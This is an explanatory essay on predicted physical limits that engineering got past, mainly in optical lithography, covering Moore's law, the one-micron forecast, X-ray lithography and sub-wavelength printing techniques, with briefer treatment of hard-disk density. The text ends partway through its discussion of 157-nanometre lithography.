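# Predicted physical limits that engineering got past in chips, hard disks and optical fibre

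## What a predicted physical wall is and how such forecasts are made

A predicted physical wall is a published forecast that physics will stop some measure of a technology's performance from improving beyond a stated value or after a stated date. Engineers have made such forecasts about computer chips, hard disks and the glass fibres that carry internet traffic, and in several well-documented cases the measure kept improving long past the forecast value. Other limits held. For example, the clock speed of processors, the rate at which a chip steps through its work, rose steeply until the mid-2000s but has risen slowly since. This record is relevant to a newer dispute over whether AI systems will keep improving as developers train them with more computing power. To interpret the record, readers need to know what the forecasters measured and how they used a formula to predict a date.

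### What engineers measure

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the metal wires between them. Manufacturers print its patterns by optical lithography. They shine light through a patterned plate called a mask and project the image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating called resist. Half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, is a better measure of how finely a machine can print than the width of a single line, because a manufacturer can thin a line after printing it without fitting any more lines into the space. When the half-pitch falls by 30 per cent, a circuit shrinks to about half its old area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many transistors fit.

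The names that manufacturers give to chip generations don't show how close chips are to a physical limit. Samuel K. Moore reports in *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that Intel's "22-nanometre" chips of 2011 had a half-pitch of 40 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A reader who took the names literally would expect a "1-nanometre" chip to have parts five silicon atoms wide, and would conclude that chips could shrink no further, which their real dimensions do not show.

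The measure for hard disks is areal density, the number of bits per square inch of disk surface. At one terabit (a million million bits) per square inch, each bit has an area equal to a square about 25 nanometres on a side. A manufacturer can also increase a drive's capacity without increasing areal density, by adding disks. Seagate's current drives have ten disks, according to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+* (2026), so 4 terabytes per disk gives 40 terabytes per drive.

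An optical fibre carries data as light, and engineers rate it in bits per second. This rate is the range of light frequencies in use, measured in hertz, multiplied by the number of bits per second that each hertz carries. A fibre with 5 terahertz of usable range and 4 bits per second per hertz would carry 20 terabits per second. The choice of unit also matters here, because doubling the number of fibres in a cable doubles the data the cable carries without changing the capacity of each fibre.

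### Moore's law

Forecasts about chips nearly always rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. It began as an argument about cost by Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he noted that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more components, but also raises the chance of a defect that ruins the chip. At any given time, therefore, a certain number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and extrapolated to 65,000 for 1975.

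The extrapolation held up well. In 1975 Moore divided the growth into larger chips, finer features and what he called "cleverness", mainly squeezing out wasted space. Cleverness accounted for about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and the newest memory chips had no wasted space left. Losing half the logarithmic growth turns doubling every year into doubling every two years, which became Moore's new forecast. Its one mistake was the timing. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled postponing the slowdown by five years because Intel had denser memories of the same type almost ready. Those products never came to market, and the rate changed at once. This was an early case of a correctly predicted limit, though it applied to only one source of growth.

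The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, came from David House, an Intel colleague of Moore's who was estimating processor performance. Moore's own law does not cover speed, and he said in a 2003 conference talk that he had only ever proposed doubling periods of one year and two years. The law is also not a law of nature. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy that set the industry's targets. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, explains that once companies recognised that a new generation arrived every three years, they moved to two years to get ahead of their rivals, which sped up the trend.

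Whether Moore's law has ended therefore depends on the version. EMSNow's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence* reports that Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, put the doubling time at nearer three years. That is slower than the 1975 rate, but still a regular doubling. The cost version has held up less well. *Is Moore's law dead?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, points out that smaller chips are no longer reliably cheaper, and lower cost was the point of the 1965 article.

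### Law limits, method limits and cost limits

The word "limit" can mean at least three things. A law limit follows from physical or mathematical law and applies to every design. A method limit applies only to one design, or only while certain quantities stay fixed. A cost limit is the point past which improvement is still possible but nobody will pay for it.

They are easy to confuse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a firm stores data by burning pits into a steel plate with a laser. The pits are 10 microns apart (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), so each square centimetre holds a million, and the firm doubles the density every two years.

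- The atoms in the steel sit roughly 0.3 nanometres apart, so no tool can make more than about 10¹⁵ pits per square centimetre of surface. This law limit is thirty doublings, or sixty years, away.
- The firm's lens cannot form pits less than 1 micron apart. Its machine therefore stops at 100 million pits per square centimetre, a method limit that the trend reaches in a little over thirteen years.
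- Every halving of the spacing doubles the price of the machine, and customers will pay at most eight times today's price. That allows three halvings and 64 million pits per square centimetre, a cost limit twelve years off.

The lens will reach its limit in thirteen years, so a forecaster who says that physics will stop the steel plate then is wrong about the cause. Sales may stall a year sooner, or the firm may gain decades by switching to a beam of electrons, which focuses more finely than light. Even the sixty-year figure applies to a single surface, and writing in two layers would double it without breaking any law of physics.

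Real forecasts are loose in the same way. According to Lee (2026), in *Seagate sets 5TB hard drive target for next year*, the disk maker Seagate told customers in 2013 that magnetic storage had a theoretical limit of about 1 terabit per square inch. This is the superparamagnetic limit, at which the magnetic grains on a disk become so small that heat alone can flip them and erase data. Yet Seagate also expected heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a laser briefly warms the spot being written, to reach 5 terabits per square inch. Both statements can be true only if the "theoretical limit" was a method limit, one that held for the disk materials and writing heads of the time.

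Cost limits get less attention than physical ones, perhaps because they come without an equation. Kline and Rosenberg argued in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986) that a successful innovation has to meet both technical and market needs. By 1995 the market side worried Moore at least as much as the physics. A piece of production equipment had cost about $12,000 when Intel opened in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. To show that revenue could not keep pace for long, Moore extended the industry's growth trend from 0.1 per cent of world output in 1986. On that trend, the industry would reach 1 per cent around 2005, 10 per cent around 2025 and the entire world economy by mid-century.

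### From a formula to a date

To predict a wall, most forecasters start with a formula that relates performance to a few physical quantities. They insert the best values those quantities have or seem likely to have, and get a maximum performance. They then project how much performance users will want in each future year, and predict that the wall will come when demand reaches the maximum.

Lithography supplies the model case. The smallest feature that a machine can print follows the Rayleigh criterion:

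R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the size of the feature and λ the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k1 reflects the quality of everything else, including the mask, the illumination and the resist. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) used interviews with more than a hundred people in and around the lithography industry to reconstruct the calculation that experts made in 1977. They took k1 to be about 1.0 and the largest practical aperture to be about 0.167. With the light then in use, at 436 nanometres, the formula gives 2.6 microns. Experts doubted that optical machines could use wavelengths much below 240 nanometres, so the predicted limit was 0.240 divided by 0.167, or 1.44 microns.

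To predict when chipmakers will reach a limit, a forecaster also needs to know how fast feature sizes are shrinking. In the 2003 talk Moore described feature sizes as having halved about every six years since the early integrated circuits. Going from 2.6 to 1.44 microns takes a little less than one halving, so a forecaster in 1977 who used that rate would have expected chipmakers to reach the limit in about 1982. Forecasters were still using this method when Henderson wrote in 1994. By then industry experts had moved the limit to about 0.20 microns, and at the pace of the time chipmakers would need something finer within three to four years.

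The chip industry drew up its demand line collectively in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a shared 15-year plan. In 2004, Robert Doering described the plan as an extrapolation of recent trends for hundreds of quantities, colour-coded by how risky each one looked. Its successor made the same type of forecast in 2020. Paolo Gargini, who led both roadmaps, told *IEEE Spectrum* that chipmakers would reach the limit of lithography around 2029 and then have to stack transistors in layers.

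The recipe's weakness is its inputs. The Rayleigh criterion rests on how light spreads as it passes through an opening, which nobody expects to change. But the values 1.0, 0.167 and 240 nanometres were judgements about lenses, materials and light sources, and the predicted limit holds only as long as all three do. Stating the result to two decimal places, as 1.44 microns, makes it look like a physical constant. The demand line can also fail. Moore remarked in 1975 that silicon wafers could be expected to keep growing as they had, and a colleague later calculated that this implied 57-inch wafers by 2000. When Moore told this story as a warning about extending exponentials, the industry was using wafers of about 12 inches.

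### The S-curve

In the 1980s, management scholars developed a general theory behind this kind of forecast, in which a technology passes through a life cycle. Progress is slow while engineers try out rival designs, fast once the industry settles on a dominant one, and slow again as that design nears its limit. Plotted against the effort spent, performance traces an S-shaped curve. Richard Foster's *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986) attributed the flat top of the curve to physical limits. Foster argued that a sailing ship's speed is limited by how efficiently sails turn wind into motion, however well shipwrights refine the ship. Devendra Sahal had reached a related conclusion in 1985, arguing that engineers improve a design by making it bigger, smaller or more complicated, and that past some point its size or complexity makes it fail. The theory appealed to managers because it implied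 that anyone who knew the physics could tell when to abandon the old technology and invest in its successor.

A little algebra shows why the theory needed physics so badly. A common equation for an S-curve is the logistic:

P = L / (1 + e^(−r(E − E₀)))

P is performance, E is effort, r sets the steepness, E₀ marks the midpoint and L is the ceiling. While P is far below L, the equation reduces to P ≈ A·e^(rE), with A = L·e^(−rE₀), so the ceiling and the midpoint enter only through the single number A. A curve with a ceiling ten times higher and a later midpoint fits the early data just as well, so the ceiling cannot be estimated from those data. The forecaster has to take L from another source, and formulas such as the Rayleigh criterion were already available. The resulting forecast looked scientific because it combined an equation from optics, a curve through real measurements and a theory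 with examples from many industries.

Lithography appeared to confirm the theory. Henderson plotted feature size against time and against cumulative research effort and found the expected pattern of quick gains after a dominant design appeared in 1966, followed by slower gains that took more effort. But rising effort per gain is poor evidence of a law limit, since an approaching method limit or cost limit bends the curve in the same way. Teachers of the theory have been more careful than some of its users. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare puts a question mark after "Physical limit" on its diagram of Foster's curve, describes the falling returns as occurring within a given "architecture", and warns students that the curve is no magic forecasting tool.

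By 1985, James Utterback and Linsu Kim had described contrary cases in which household iceboxes improved dramatically once electric refrigerators threatened them, and gas lighting became so much more efficient that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company. Clayton Christensen, who studied disk drives, added that a firm's forecast of a limit can be self-fulfilling, because the firm moves its money to the competing technology. Henderson went further, using lithography to argue that the life cycle cannot predict a technology's limits at all.

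### Forecasts and the values reached since

It matters what a result measures, just as it does for a forecast. The 50 nanometres that Moore reported in 2003 for lines printed with 193-nanometre light is the line width, not the half-pitch. For disks, Seagate's 2013 products held 1 terabyte per disk at up to 625 gigabits per square inch. Bassani (2026), in *As data grows, Mozaic keeps scaling with it*, gives more than 4 terabytes per disk for Seagate's current HAMR drives, or about 2.5 terabits per square inch if scaled in proportion from the 2013 figures.

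The finest printing now comes from extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. In 2024 imec printed lines in resist with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres in a single exposure, on a new type of EUV machine with a larger numerical aperture, known as High-NA. In *High NA EUV lithography* (2026), imec expects the limit for usable structures to be coarser, and the finest metal lines it reports there, from 2025, have a half-pitch of 9 nanometres. ASML (2026), which manufactures the machines, reports that Intel uses them in volume production for selected layers of some processors.

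| Quantity | Predicted limit | Date of forecast | Value reached since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line width, optical lithography | 1.44 microns | 1977 | 0.05 microns (2003) |
| Line width, optical lithography | about 0.20 microns | 1994 | 0.05 microns (2003) |
| Line width, conventional optics | 0.18 microns | 1995 | 0.05 microns (2003) |
| Areal density, hard disks | about 1 terabit per square inch | 2013 | about 2.5 terabits per square inch (2026) |
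| Half-pitch, EUV lithography | no further shrinking after about 2029 | 2020 | 8 nanometres, in resist (2024) |

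## The one-micron limit of optical lithography and the assumptions behind it

A better-known version of the 1977 forecast of 1.44 microns put the limit at 1 micron. Robert Doering, an engineer at Texas Instruments, recalled in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* that when he joined the company, chips had features of about 2 microns and engineers expected optical lithography to stop being useful at about 1 micron. Gordon Moore called the one-micron limit "conventional wisdom" in a late-1990s interview with Gibbs, *Gordon E. Moore*. But by 1987, most chip production used optical machines that resolved a half-pitch of 0.75 microns, according to Lin in *Marching of the microlithography horses* (2007). The forecast failed because of the way these machines form an image.

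### How a projection exposure works

Chipmakers build a circuit layer by layer, repeating the same printing process for each one. They coat the wafer with resist, and a machine lines up the mask's image with the layer below and projects it onto the resist through lenses or mirrors. In a positive resist, light makes the exposed parts soluble, so a developer washes them away. The chipmaker then etches the uncovered material and strips off the remaining resist. By the early 1990s a chip could need twenty such rounds.

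The image is never a perfect copy of the mask, because light spreads when it passes through narrow gaps. A mask with evenly spaced lines splits the light into separate beams. One goes straight on, and the next leaves at an angle whose sine equals the wavelength divided by the spacing of the lines. Finer lines therefore send light out at wider angles. If the lens is too narrow to catch the angled beams, only the straight one reaches the wafer and exposes it evenly, so no lines print.

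This is the physics behind the resolution formula, R = k1 × λ / NA. The wavelength λ determines how much the light spreads. The numerical aperture, NA, is the sine of the angle between the axis and the edge of the cone of light that converges on the wafer. At an NA of 0.167, that angle is less than 10 degrees. The factor k1 accounts for the rest of the process.

A second formula gives the depth of focus, which is how far the wafer's surface can stray from the ideal height before the image blurs:

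Depth of focus = k2 × λ / NA²

Here k2 is another process factor, which Henderson puts at 0.5. The aperture is squared because a wider cone of light spreads faster above and below the point of focus, and less spreading is enough to blur the finer detail. Halving the wavelength or doubling the aperture halves the size of the smallest resolvable feature, but the first halves the depth of focus while the second cuts it to a quarter.

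### Where the ceiling of 0.167 came from

A wafer is slightly uneven, and every layer already printed on it adds bumps. Around 1980, chipmakers wanted a depth of focus about three times the resolution to give themselves a margin. That demand is enough to fix the largest aperture they could use:

k2 × λ / NA² = 3 × k1 × λ / NA

NA = k2 / (3 × k1) = 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167

The wavelength cancels out, so the ceiling on the aperture was the same for all wavelengths. With the aperture fixed and k1 taken as 1.0, the only way to print finer lines was to shorten the wavelength. At 240 nanometres, the shortest wavelength that experts thought practical, the calculated limit on line width was 1.44 microns and the depth of focus was 4.3 microns.

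The machines of the day seemed to confirm the limit. Between 1974 and 1980 most chipmakers used scanning projection aligners, which swept an image of the whole mask across the whole wafer with curved mirrors. The mirrors worked at almost any wavelength, but engineers found it very hard to raise their aperture above 0.167. Lin, who worked on lithography at IBM and later at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, gives slightly different values for the same type of machine. He uses an aperture of 0.18 and a k1 of 0.8 to calculate a half-pitch of 1.6 microns at a wavelength of 365 nanometres and 1.1 microns at 254. The forecast therefore does not depend on Henderson's reconstruction alone, and small differences in the inputs are enough to change the result from 1.44 microns to "about one".

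### Changing one assumption at a time

The assumption that the machine would use mirrors was the first to fail. A newer machine, the stepper, prints a small area through a glass lens, moves the wafer along and prints again. Its lens has to cover only about a square centimetre, and engineers can give a lens a wide aperture much more easily when it covers a small area. Lin calculated that a stepper with an aperture of 0.28 resolves 1.25 microns with 436-nanometre light, which is finer than the mirror scanner resolves with 365-nanometre light.

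Henderson dates the first aligners of this kind to 1978 and their general acceptance to 1980, but Lin describes a Canon stepper from 1975 with an aperture of 0.31. If Lin's date is right, a machine had already exceeded the supposed ceiling two years before experts used that ceiling in their forecast.

Those experts also believed there was little left to discover about making lenses. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese firms with long experience in optics, entered the industry in the early 1980s and made a series of advances that took years to reach their Western rivals. Henderson estimates that the larger lenses lowered the limit to around 0.9 microns with the old 436-nanometre light, and to around 0.5 microns at the shorter wavelength.

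Better lenses would have been little use, however, if chipmakers had kept requiring a depth of focus three times the resolution. With an aperture of 0.43 and 240-nanometre light, a machine resolves 0.56 microns and has a depth of focus of 0.65 microns, but the rule would have required 1.7. As the machines neared their limits, chipmakers worked harder to control focus, and by the early 1990s the most advanced chipmakers could manage with a depth of focus equal to the resolution. Replacing the 3 in the calculation with 1 raises the aperture ceiling to 0.50 and lowers the resolution limit at 240 nanometres to 0.48 microns.

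k1 also fell as resists, process control and alignment improved, from 1.0 to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 under more controlled conditions. With the old mirrors, this change would have moved the limit to 1.15 microns in production and 0.72 in the laboratory. The table shows how the changes combine, with the wavelength held at 240 nanometres.

| Assumptions | k1 | NA | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
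| Forecast of 1977 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 microns |
| Better resists and process control only | 0.8 | 0.167 | 1.15 microns |
| Larger lenses and one-to-one focus ratio only | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 microns |
| All of these, in production | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 microns |
| All of these, in controlled conditions | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 microns |

The last figure is close to the 0.20 microns that experts quoted in 1994. The limit had fallen by a factor of six with the same formula and wavelength. The 1.44-micron figure was a method limit, tied to one type of machine and how its customers worked.

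### Why the experts believed it

Henderson's evidence covers almost the whole history of the industry, with research spending and sales by product for every development project from 1962, when work on the first commercial aligner began, to 1986. Henderson also interviewed people from the firms between March 1987 and May 1988, including the senior design engineer of each project where possible. People can remember events as tidier than they were when interviewed ten years after a forecast, so Henderson sent each firm's history back to the people interviewed and discussed corrections by telephone.

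The study's main finding is that engineers had mistaken the current performance of their equipment for an absolute limit. Through years of small improvements to one design, they had learned what lenses, resists and customers could do, and they no longer considered that this might change. For example, the value of k1 summed up much poorly understood knowledge about a particular manufacturing process, but it looked like a constant once an engineer had written it down as 1.0.

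Henderson adds that the error could easily have gone unnoticed. If another technology had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have plausibly attributed its end to the limit given by the resolution formula. This is a good reason to be wary of neat accounts of why a technology stopped improving. But a study of one industry where the forecast failed cannot show how often such forecasts fail, so Henderson's broader doubts about predicting limits from physics need more cases to support them.

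Knowing about the earlier mistake did not stop later forecasters from making similar ones. In 1995 Moore saw no way for conventional optics to get past 0.18 microns, though he admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level". About two years later he told Gibbs that optics would probably reach 0.13. Lin, a specialist in lowering k1, wrote in 1987 that 0.18 microns was "not impossible", which was a bold claim at the time. He later called it too pessimistic because he had not foreseen chemical-mechanical polishing, which grinds each layer flat with a reactive slurry. Polishing cut the required depth of focus from 650 nanometres to less than 200.

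Lin's next forecast also failed. In a 1997 interview, Su's *Microlithography*, he said that commercial production would stop at about 0.13 to 0.15 microns and that this limit would stand "for a long, long time". Ten years later he was describing the optical manufacture of circuits with 45-nanometre features. He understood the formulas as well as anyone but, like the experts of 1977, he could estimate only the effects of improvements he already knew about.

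### The X-ray programme

The one-micron forecast led companies to spend heavily on replacements for optical lithography. The two main candidates were electron beams and X-rays, which have wavelengths hundreds of times shorter than those of ultraviolet light. Experts expected one of them to take over before 1990.

In 1977, X-ray lithography was nearly ready for the feature sizes that optical machines went on to print. McCoy (1977), in *X-Ray Lithography For Integrated Circuits*, judged the existing masks, resists and sources good enough for circuits with features of 1 to 5 microns. Finer features were harder because engineers could not yet align layers to within 0.1 microns and had no intense source of parallel X-rays. Designers built the first X-ray aligners for features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 an X-ray machine needed to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying.

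IBM went further with X-ray lithography than any other American company. It spent ten years on research at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and in July 1989 it made a working circuit with 0.5-micron features, using X-rays for all ten exposures. The X-rays came from a synchrotron, a ring in which magnets bend the path of fast electrons and make them radiate. IBM then built a dedicated facility at East Fishkill, New York, for about $100 million (*Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography*, Physics Today, 1991). Henderson puts IBM's total investment in X-ray lithography at more than a billion dollars by 1994. Japan's major chipmakers had their own programmes, and thirteen companies there shared a consortium with a $100 million budget.

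IBM's work on X-ray lithography continued long after optical lithography had gone below one micron. After running the East Fishkill facility for five years, its staff still argued in Semiconductor Digest that X-rays were the best option for future manufacturing. In April 1998, according to The Chip Insider's *IBM using 1X x-ray lithography* (1998), IBM was using X-rays to print one critical layer of 0.15-micron processors. Successive layers lined up to within 50 nanometres, which the newsletter called marginal for features of that size. IBM had not shown that X-rays could print circuits better or more cheaply than light.

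### Why the shorter wavelength lost

The resolution formula gives finer lines at shorter wavelengths, but it applies to machines that focus an image. Engineers had no lens for X-rays of about 1 nanometre, so they placed the mask some 10 to 50 microns above the wafer and printed its shadow. In shadow printing, the blur is roughly the square root of the product of the wavelength and the gap. With a gap of 10 microns, 400-nanometre light blurs by about 2 microns and 1-nanometre X-rays by about 0.1. A wavelength 400 times shorter therefore gives lines only about 20 times finer. Lin estimated a resolution of 0.15 microns for practical manufacturing with a 10-micron gap, no better than he then expected from light.

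The lack of a lens also made the masks extremely difficult to produce. A stepper's mask can be five times larger than the printed pattern, and the lens shrinks the mask's errors along with the pattern. An X-ray mask has to be the same size as the circuit. Lin compared two otherwise identical systems and found a total line-width error of 9 per cent with a fourfold reduction and 17 per cent with none. The X-ray mask was also fragile, because it was a membrane a few microns thick that had to carry a metal pattern thick enough to stop X-rays. Moore described the resulting features as "tall, skinny". Peckerar and Maldonado (1993), in their review *X-ray lithography*, named making a defect-free full-size mask as the major barrier to success in the near term.

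The commercial problem would have remained even with a perfect mask. A synchrotron came as a single unit feeding about twenty printing stations, so a factory could not buy one to add a little capacity. Chipmakers also did not want to abandon their large investments in optical equipment.

Electron beams could draw fine enough lines, but they were slow. Pease (2005), in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, recalls that researchers drew lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature three years later. But an electron beam usually draws features one after another, whereas a lens projects millions at once, and a finer pattern takes the beam longer. Strengthening the beam helps only up to a point, because electrons repel each other. Herriott (1983), in *The Development of Device Lithography*, reports that electron-beam machines processed up to about 6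 wafers an hour, compared with 30 to 40 for steppers and 100 for the newest mirror scanners. Herriott worked for Perkin-Elmer, which made the scanners, but Moore and Lin also considered electron beams too slow for mass production.

Electron beams did win the market for making masks, because a factory needs only one good copy of a mask and can wait for it. By the late 1970s they could write most masks in about 20 minutes. These better masks helped extend the use of optical lithography, which electron beams had been expected to replace.

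Herriott also noted that since the early 1970s the industry had assumed that optical lithography was at its limit and would be replaced within a few years. He wrote that the practical limits had turned out to be aligning the layers and controlling line width. If so, the greatest advantage of X-rays and electron beams was in resolution, which was not yet limiting chipmakers.

Pease concluded that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. On that basis, he called it irrational to keep pursuing X-ray lithography at a wavelength of 13 nanometres. Chipmakers later adopted this technique, under the name EUV, for their most advanced chips. Mirrors can reflect 13.5-nanometre light, so an EUV machine can project a reduced image from a larger mask, which shadow printing with shorter X-rays could not do.

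Start-ups have recently revived the idea of using shorter-wavelength X-rays from a particle accelerator. The American company Substrate raised $100 million for it, according to *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (Hutcheson, 2025). *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography* (Li, 2026) reports on a second company. Heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* noted that Substrate's announcement gave few technical details and no timetable. Hutcheson considers Substrate's approach very similar to IBM's in the early 1990s. He expects the next opening for a new production technology in 2030, and thinks early machines would have had to be shipping by late 2025 to meet it.

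## Printing features smaller than the wavelength of light

By the late 1990s chipmakers were already printing features smaller than the wavelength of the light they used. Intel made 200-nanometre features with 248-nanometre light, according to MIT Technology Review (1999). The industry still expected this method to reach its limit soon. The magazine described a "100-nanometer barrier", beyond which the industry's roadmap had no agreed way of making chips. When 120 experts met in December 1998 to choose a successor, they ranked extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light first and a method that used electron beams second.

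Other estimates put the limit at 120 nanometres. In May 1999, researchers at Bell Labs used light to make one working experimental flash memory cell with features as small as 80 nanometres, a third smaller than that limit. Factories were printing features of 180 nanometres at the time, according to *Bell Labs Extends Limits of Optical Lithography* (1999). The team used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which factories had not yet adopted, and a mask that shifted the phase of the light. *Optical photolithography breaks the size barrier* (2002) reported that they also developed a new resist and put a layer beneath it to absorb light that would otherwise have reflected off the silicon.

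Burn Lin, for example, arrived at a forecast of 130 nanometres by putting a wavelength of 193 nanometres, an aperture of 0.65 and a k1 of 0.44 into the resolution formula (0.44 × 193 / 0.65 ≈ 130). Lens makers later doubled the aperture, which Lin had not expected. Process engineers also lowered k1, but optics sets a minimum of 0.25.

### Why a single exposure has a floor

A mask with evenly spaced lines splits the light into separate beams, which determine the floor. If the lines on the wafer have pitch p, twice the half-pitch, the sines of the angles of neighbouring beams differ by λ/p.

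One beam on its own prints no lines, but two neighbouring beams that cross produce stripes with a pitch of p, bright where their crests arrive together and dark where a crest meets a trough. The lens therefore has to pass at least two beams. The rest is geometry:

1. The lens passes beams whose sines lie between −NA and +NA, a range of 2NA.
2. If light strikes the mask head-on, the beam that goes straight through passes the middle of the lens. Its neighbours lie λ/p to either side and get through only if λ/p is no larger than NA. The finest pitch is then λ/NA, and the finest half-pitch is 0.5 × λ/NA.
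3. If light strikes the mask at a slant, the straight beam can pass one edge of the lens while one neighbour passes the opposite edge. They can then be 2NA apart, so the finest pitch is λ/(2NA) and the finest half-pitch is 0.25 × λ/NA.

Two beams cannot be further apart than the full width of the lens, whatever the mask, lamp or resist. In *Optical litho*, an article defending optical printing, Brueck (2004) therefore calls 0.25 the fundamental limit of k1. Physical law sets this limit for a single projected image, but a chipmaker can get past it by building up a layer from several images.

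The floor also restricts only the spacing of lines, and a single line can be much narrower. In *Subwavelength Optical Lithography with Phase-Shift Photomasks* (2003), Fritze, Tyrrell and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported using 248-nanometre light to make isolated transistor gates 25 nanometres long, and some as short as 9, less than 4 per cent of the wavelength. They gave the resist extra light to narrow the dark lines, then etched the lines narrower still. For the 25-nanometre gates, the lines in the resist were 40 nanometres wide. But a dense grating printed with the same wavelength had a pitch of 212 nanometres, or a half-pitch of 106, which was above the floor of 95 for their aperture of 0.65.

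Bell Labs' figure of 80 nanometres was also a feature size. It contradicted the forecast that features would stop shrinking at 120 nanometres, but it did not show how close together light could print them.

### Lowering k1 towards the floor

An ordinary mask and lens give a k1 of about 0.6. Engineers had three main ways to lower it.

Off-axis illumination slants the light so that the lens can catch two beams from a finer grating. *Wavefront Engineering for Photolithography* (Levenson, 1993) describes versions from Nikon and Canon that lit the mask from four directions, which helped with both horizontal and vertical lines. Levenson's formula for this arrangement gives a k1 of about 0.35 at best, because a beam that enters a round lens at the upper left has less width to cross than one that enters at the far left. Light from two opposite directions can approach 0.25, but only for lines that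 run one way. Four-way lighting also printed lines at 45 degrees worse than ordinary illumination did, so designers had to avoid fine diagonal features.

A phase-shift mask makes the light from neighbouring openings cancel in the dark line between them. Light spreads as it leaves an opening, so the middle of the line receives some from both sides. With an ordinary mask, the two waves arrive in step and add up. The resist responds to brightness, which is the square of the wave's height. If each wave has a height of 0.3 at that point, the brightness is 0.6² = 0.36, twice the sum of what each wave would give alone (0.09 + 0.09). In the design that Levenson helped to invent, a transparent layer on every second opening delays the light by half a wavelength. Crests from one side then meet troughs from the other, so the waves cancel (0.3 − 0.3 = 0) and the line stays dark.

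The thickness of the layer sets the delay. In a material of refractive index n, the wavelength is n times shorter, so a thickness D holds nD/λ waves, while the same depth of air holds D/λ. For the difference to be half a wave:

D = λ / (2(n − 1))

Fritze and colleagues etched this step into the glass of the mask itself. For 248-nanometre light in quartz, it is about 244 nanometres deep.

Phase-shift masks have the same limit as slanted light. Every other opening delays the light, so the pattern on the mask repeats only every 2p and neighbouring beams are half as far apart. The straight beam disappears because the delayed half of the light cancels the other half. The two remaining beams lie on either side of the middle, at a distance of λ/(2p). The lens passes both as long as λ/(2p) is no greater than NA, so the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × λ/NA.

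The practical gain was smaller but still large. Levenson put it at about 50 per cent for gratings, and Hitachi's test patterns looked better at 0.3 microns with phase shifting than at 0.4 microns without it. Real circuits were harder to print than gratings. Wherever a delayed region of the mask borders an undelayed one, the light cancels and prints a thin dark line, even where the designer doesn't want one. Chipmakers could erase the unwanted lines with a second mask and exposure. Some shapes, such as a T, also leave no consistent way to decide which openings to delay. In 1993 nobody had a general method for designing such masks or knew how to find and repair defects in the transparent layer.

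Optical proximity correction changes the mask to compensate for distortion in the printed image. The lens cannot pass the widely angled beams that carry the finest details, so corners come out rounded, lines end too early, and a line in a dense group prints at a different width from the same line standing alone. To compensate, engineers add small squares to the mask's outer corners, widen the ends of lines into hammerheads, cut notches into inner corners, and place bars too thin to print beside isolated lines. At the University of California, Berkeley, Avideh Zakhor and Yong Liu used a computer to search for the mask whose simulated image best matched the intended shape. The resulting mask had many small pieces detached from the main figure. Optical proximity correction makes a usable circuit without letting more beams through the lens, but at low k1 the mask no longer looks much like the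 circuit.

The techniques can also be combined. Semiconductor Digest's *"Manufacturable" 100-nm features from 248-nm lithography* (1998) reports that SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, used phase-shift masks with proximity correction to print well-controlled features of 100 nanometres. SEMATECH did this a year before the Bell Labs device, using the older 248-nm light source.

*Optical lithography* (Lin, 2006) reports that k1 in production fell to about 0.4 for processors and 0.35 for memory with phase-shift masks, off-axis illumination and heavy correction. Memory makers could go lower because they print far more chips from each mask, which makes it worthwhile to tailor everything to one pattern.

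Even Levenson underestimated how small the features could get. He expected 193-nanometre light and the right masks to produce memory chips with features of about 0.14 microns, and thought anything finer might well need a dramatically new technology.

### Water in place of a shorter wavelength

As k1 neared its floor, further progress had to come from a shorter wavelength or a larger aperture. In air, the aperture equals the sine of an angle, so it cannot exceed 1, and lens makers had reached 0.93. Raising it to 0.99 would have improved resolution by only 6 per cent and made an already huge lens much harder to build. The industry therefore planned to move from 193-nanometre to 157-nanometre light.

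That move depended on lenses of calcium fluoride, a crystal that lets 157-nanometre light through. The crystal turned out to be birefringent, meaning it bends light by different amounts depending on polarisation, which blurs the image. Engineers had seen the effect before and blamed stress in the crystal. *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003) quotes Peter Silverman, who ran Intel's development of lithography equipment, as saying that "the birefringence is there anyway", even without stress. Lens makers could cancel the effect by combining crystals in two orientations, but good crystal took about three months to make, and the programme fell six to twelve months behind. The masks and the thin films that keep dust off them were also late.

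Intel, an early champion of 157-nanometre light, dropped it in May 2003. *The 157-nm Good/Bad News from Intel* (Lin, 2003) cited estimates that the machine makers had by then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. But the lens supplier Schott insisted that it could deliver in time for production in 2007, and Texas Instruments and IBM still supported the plan that summer.

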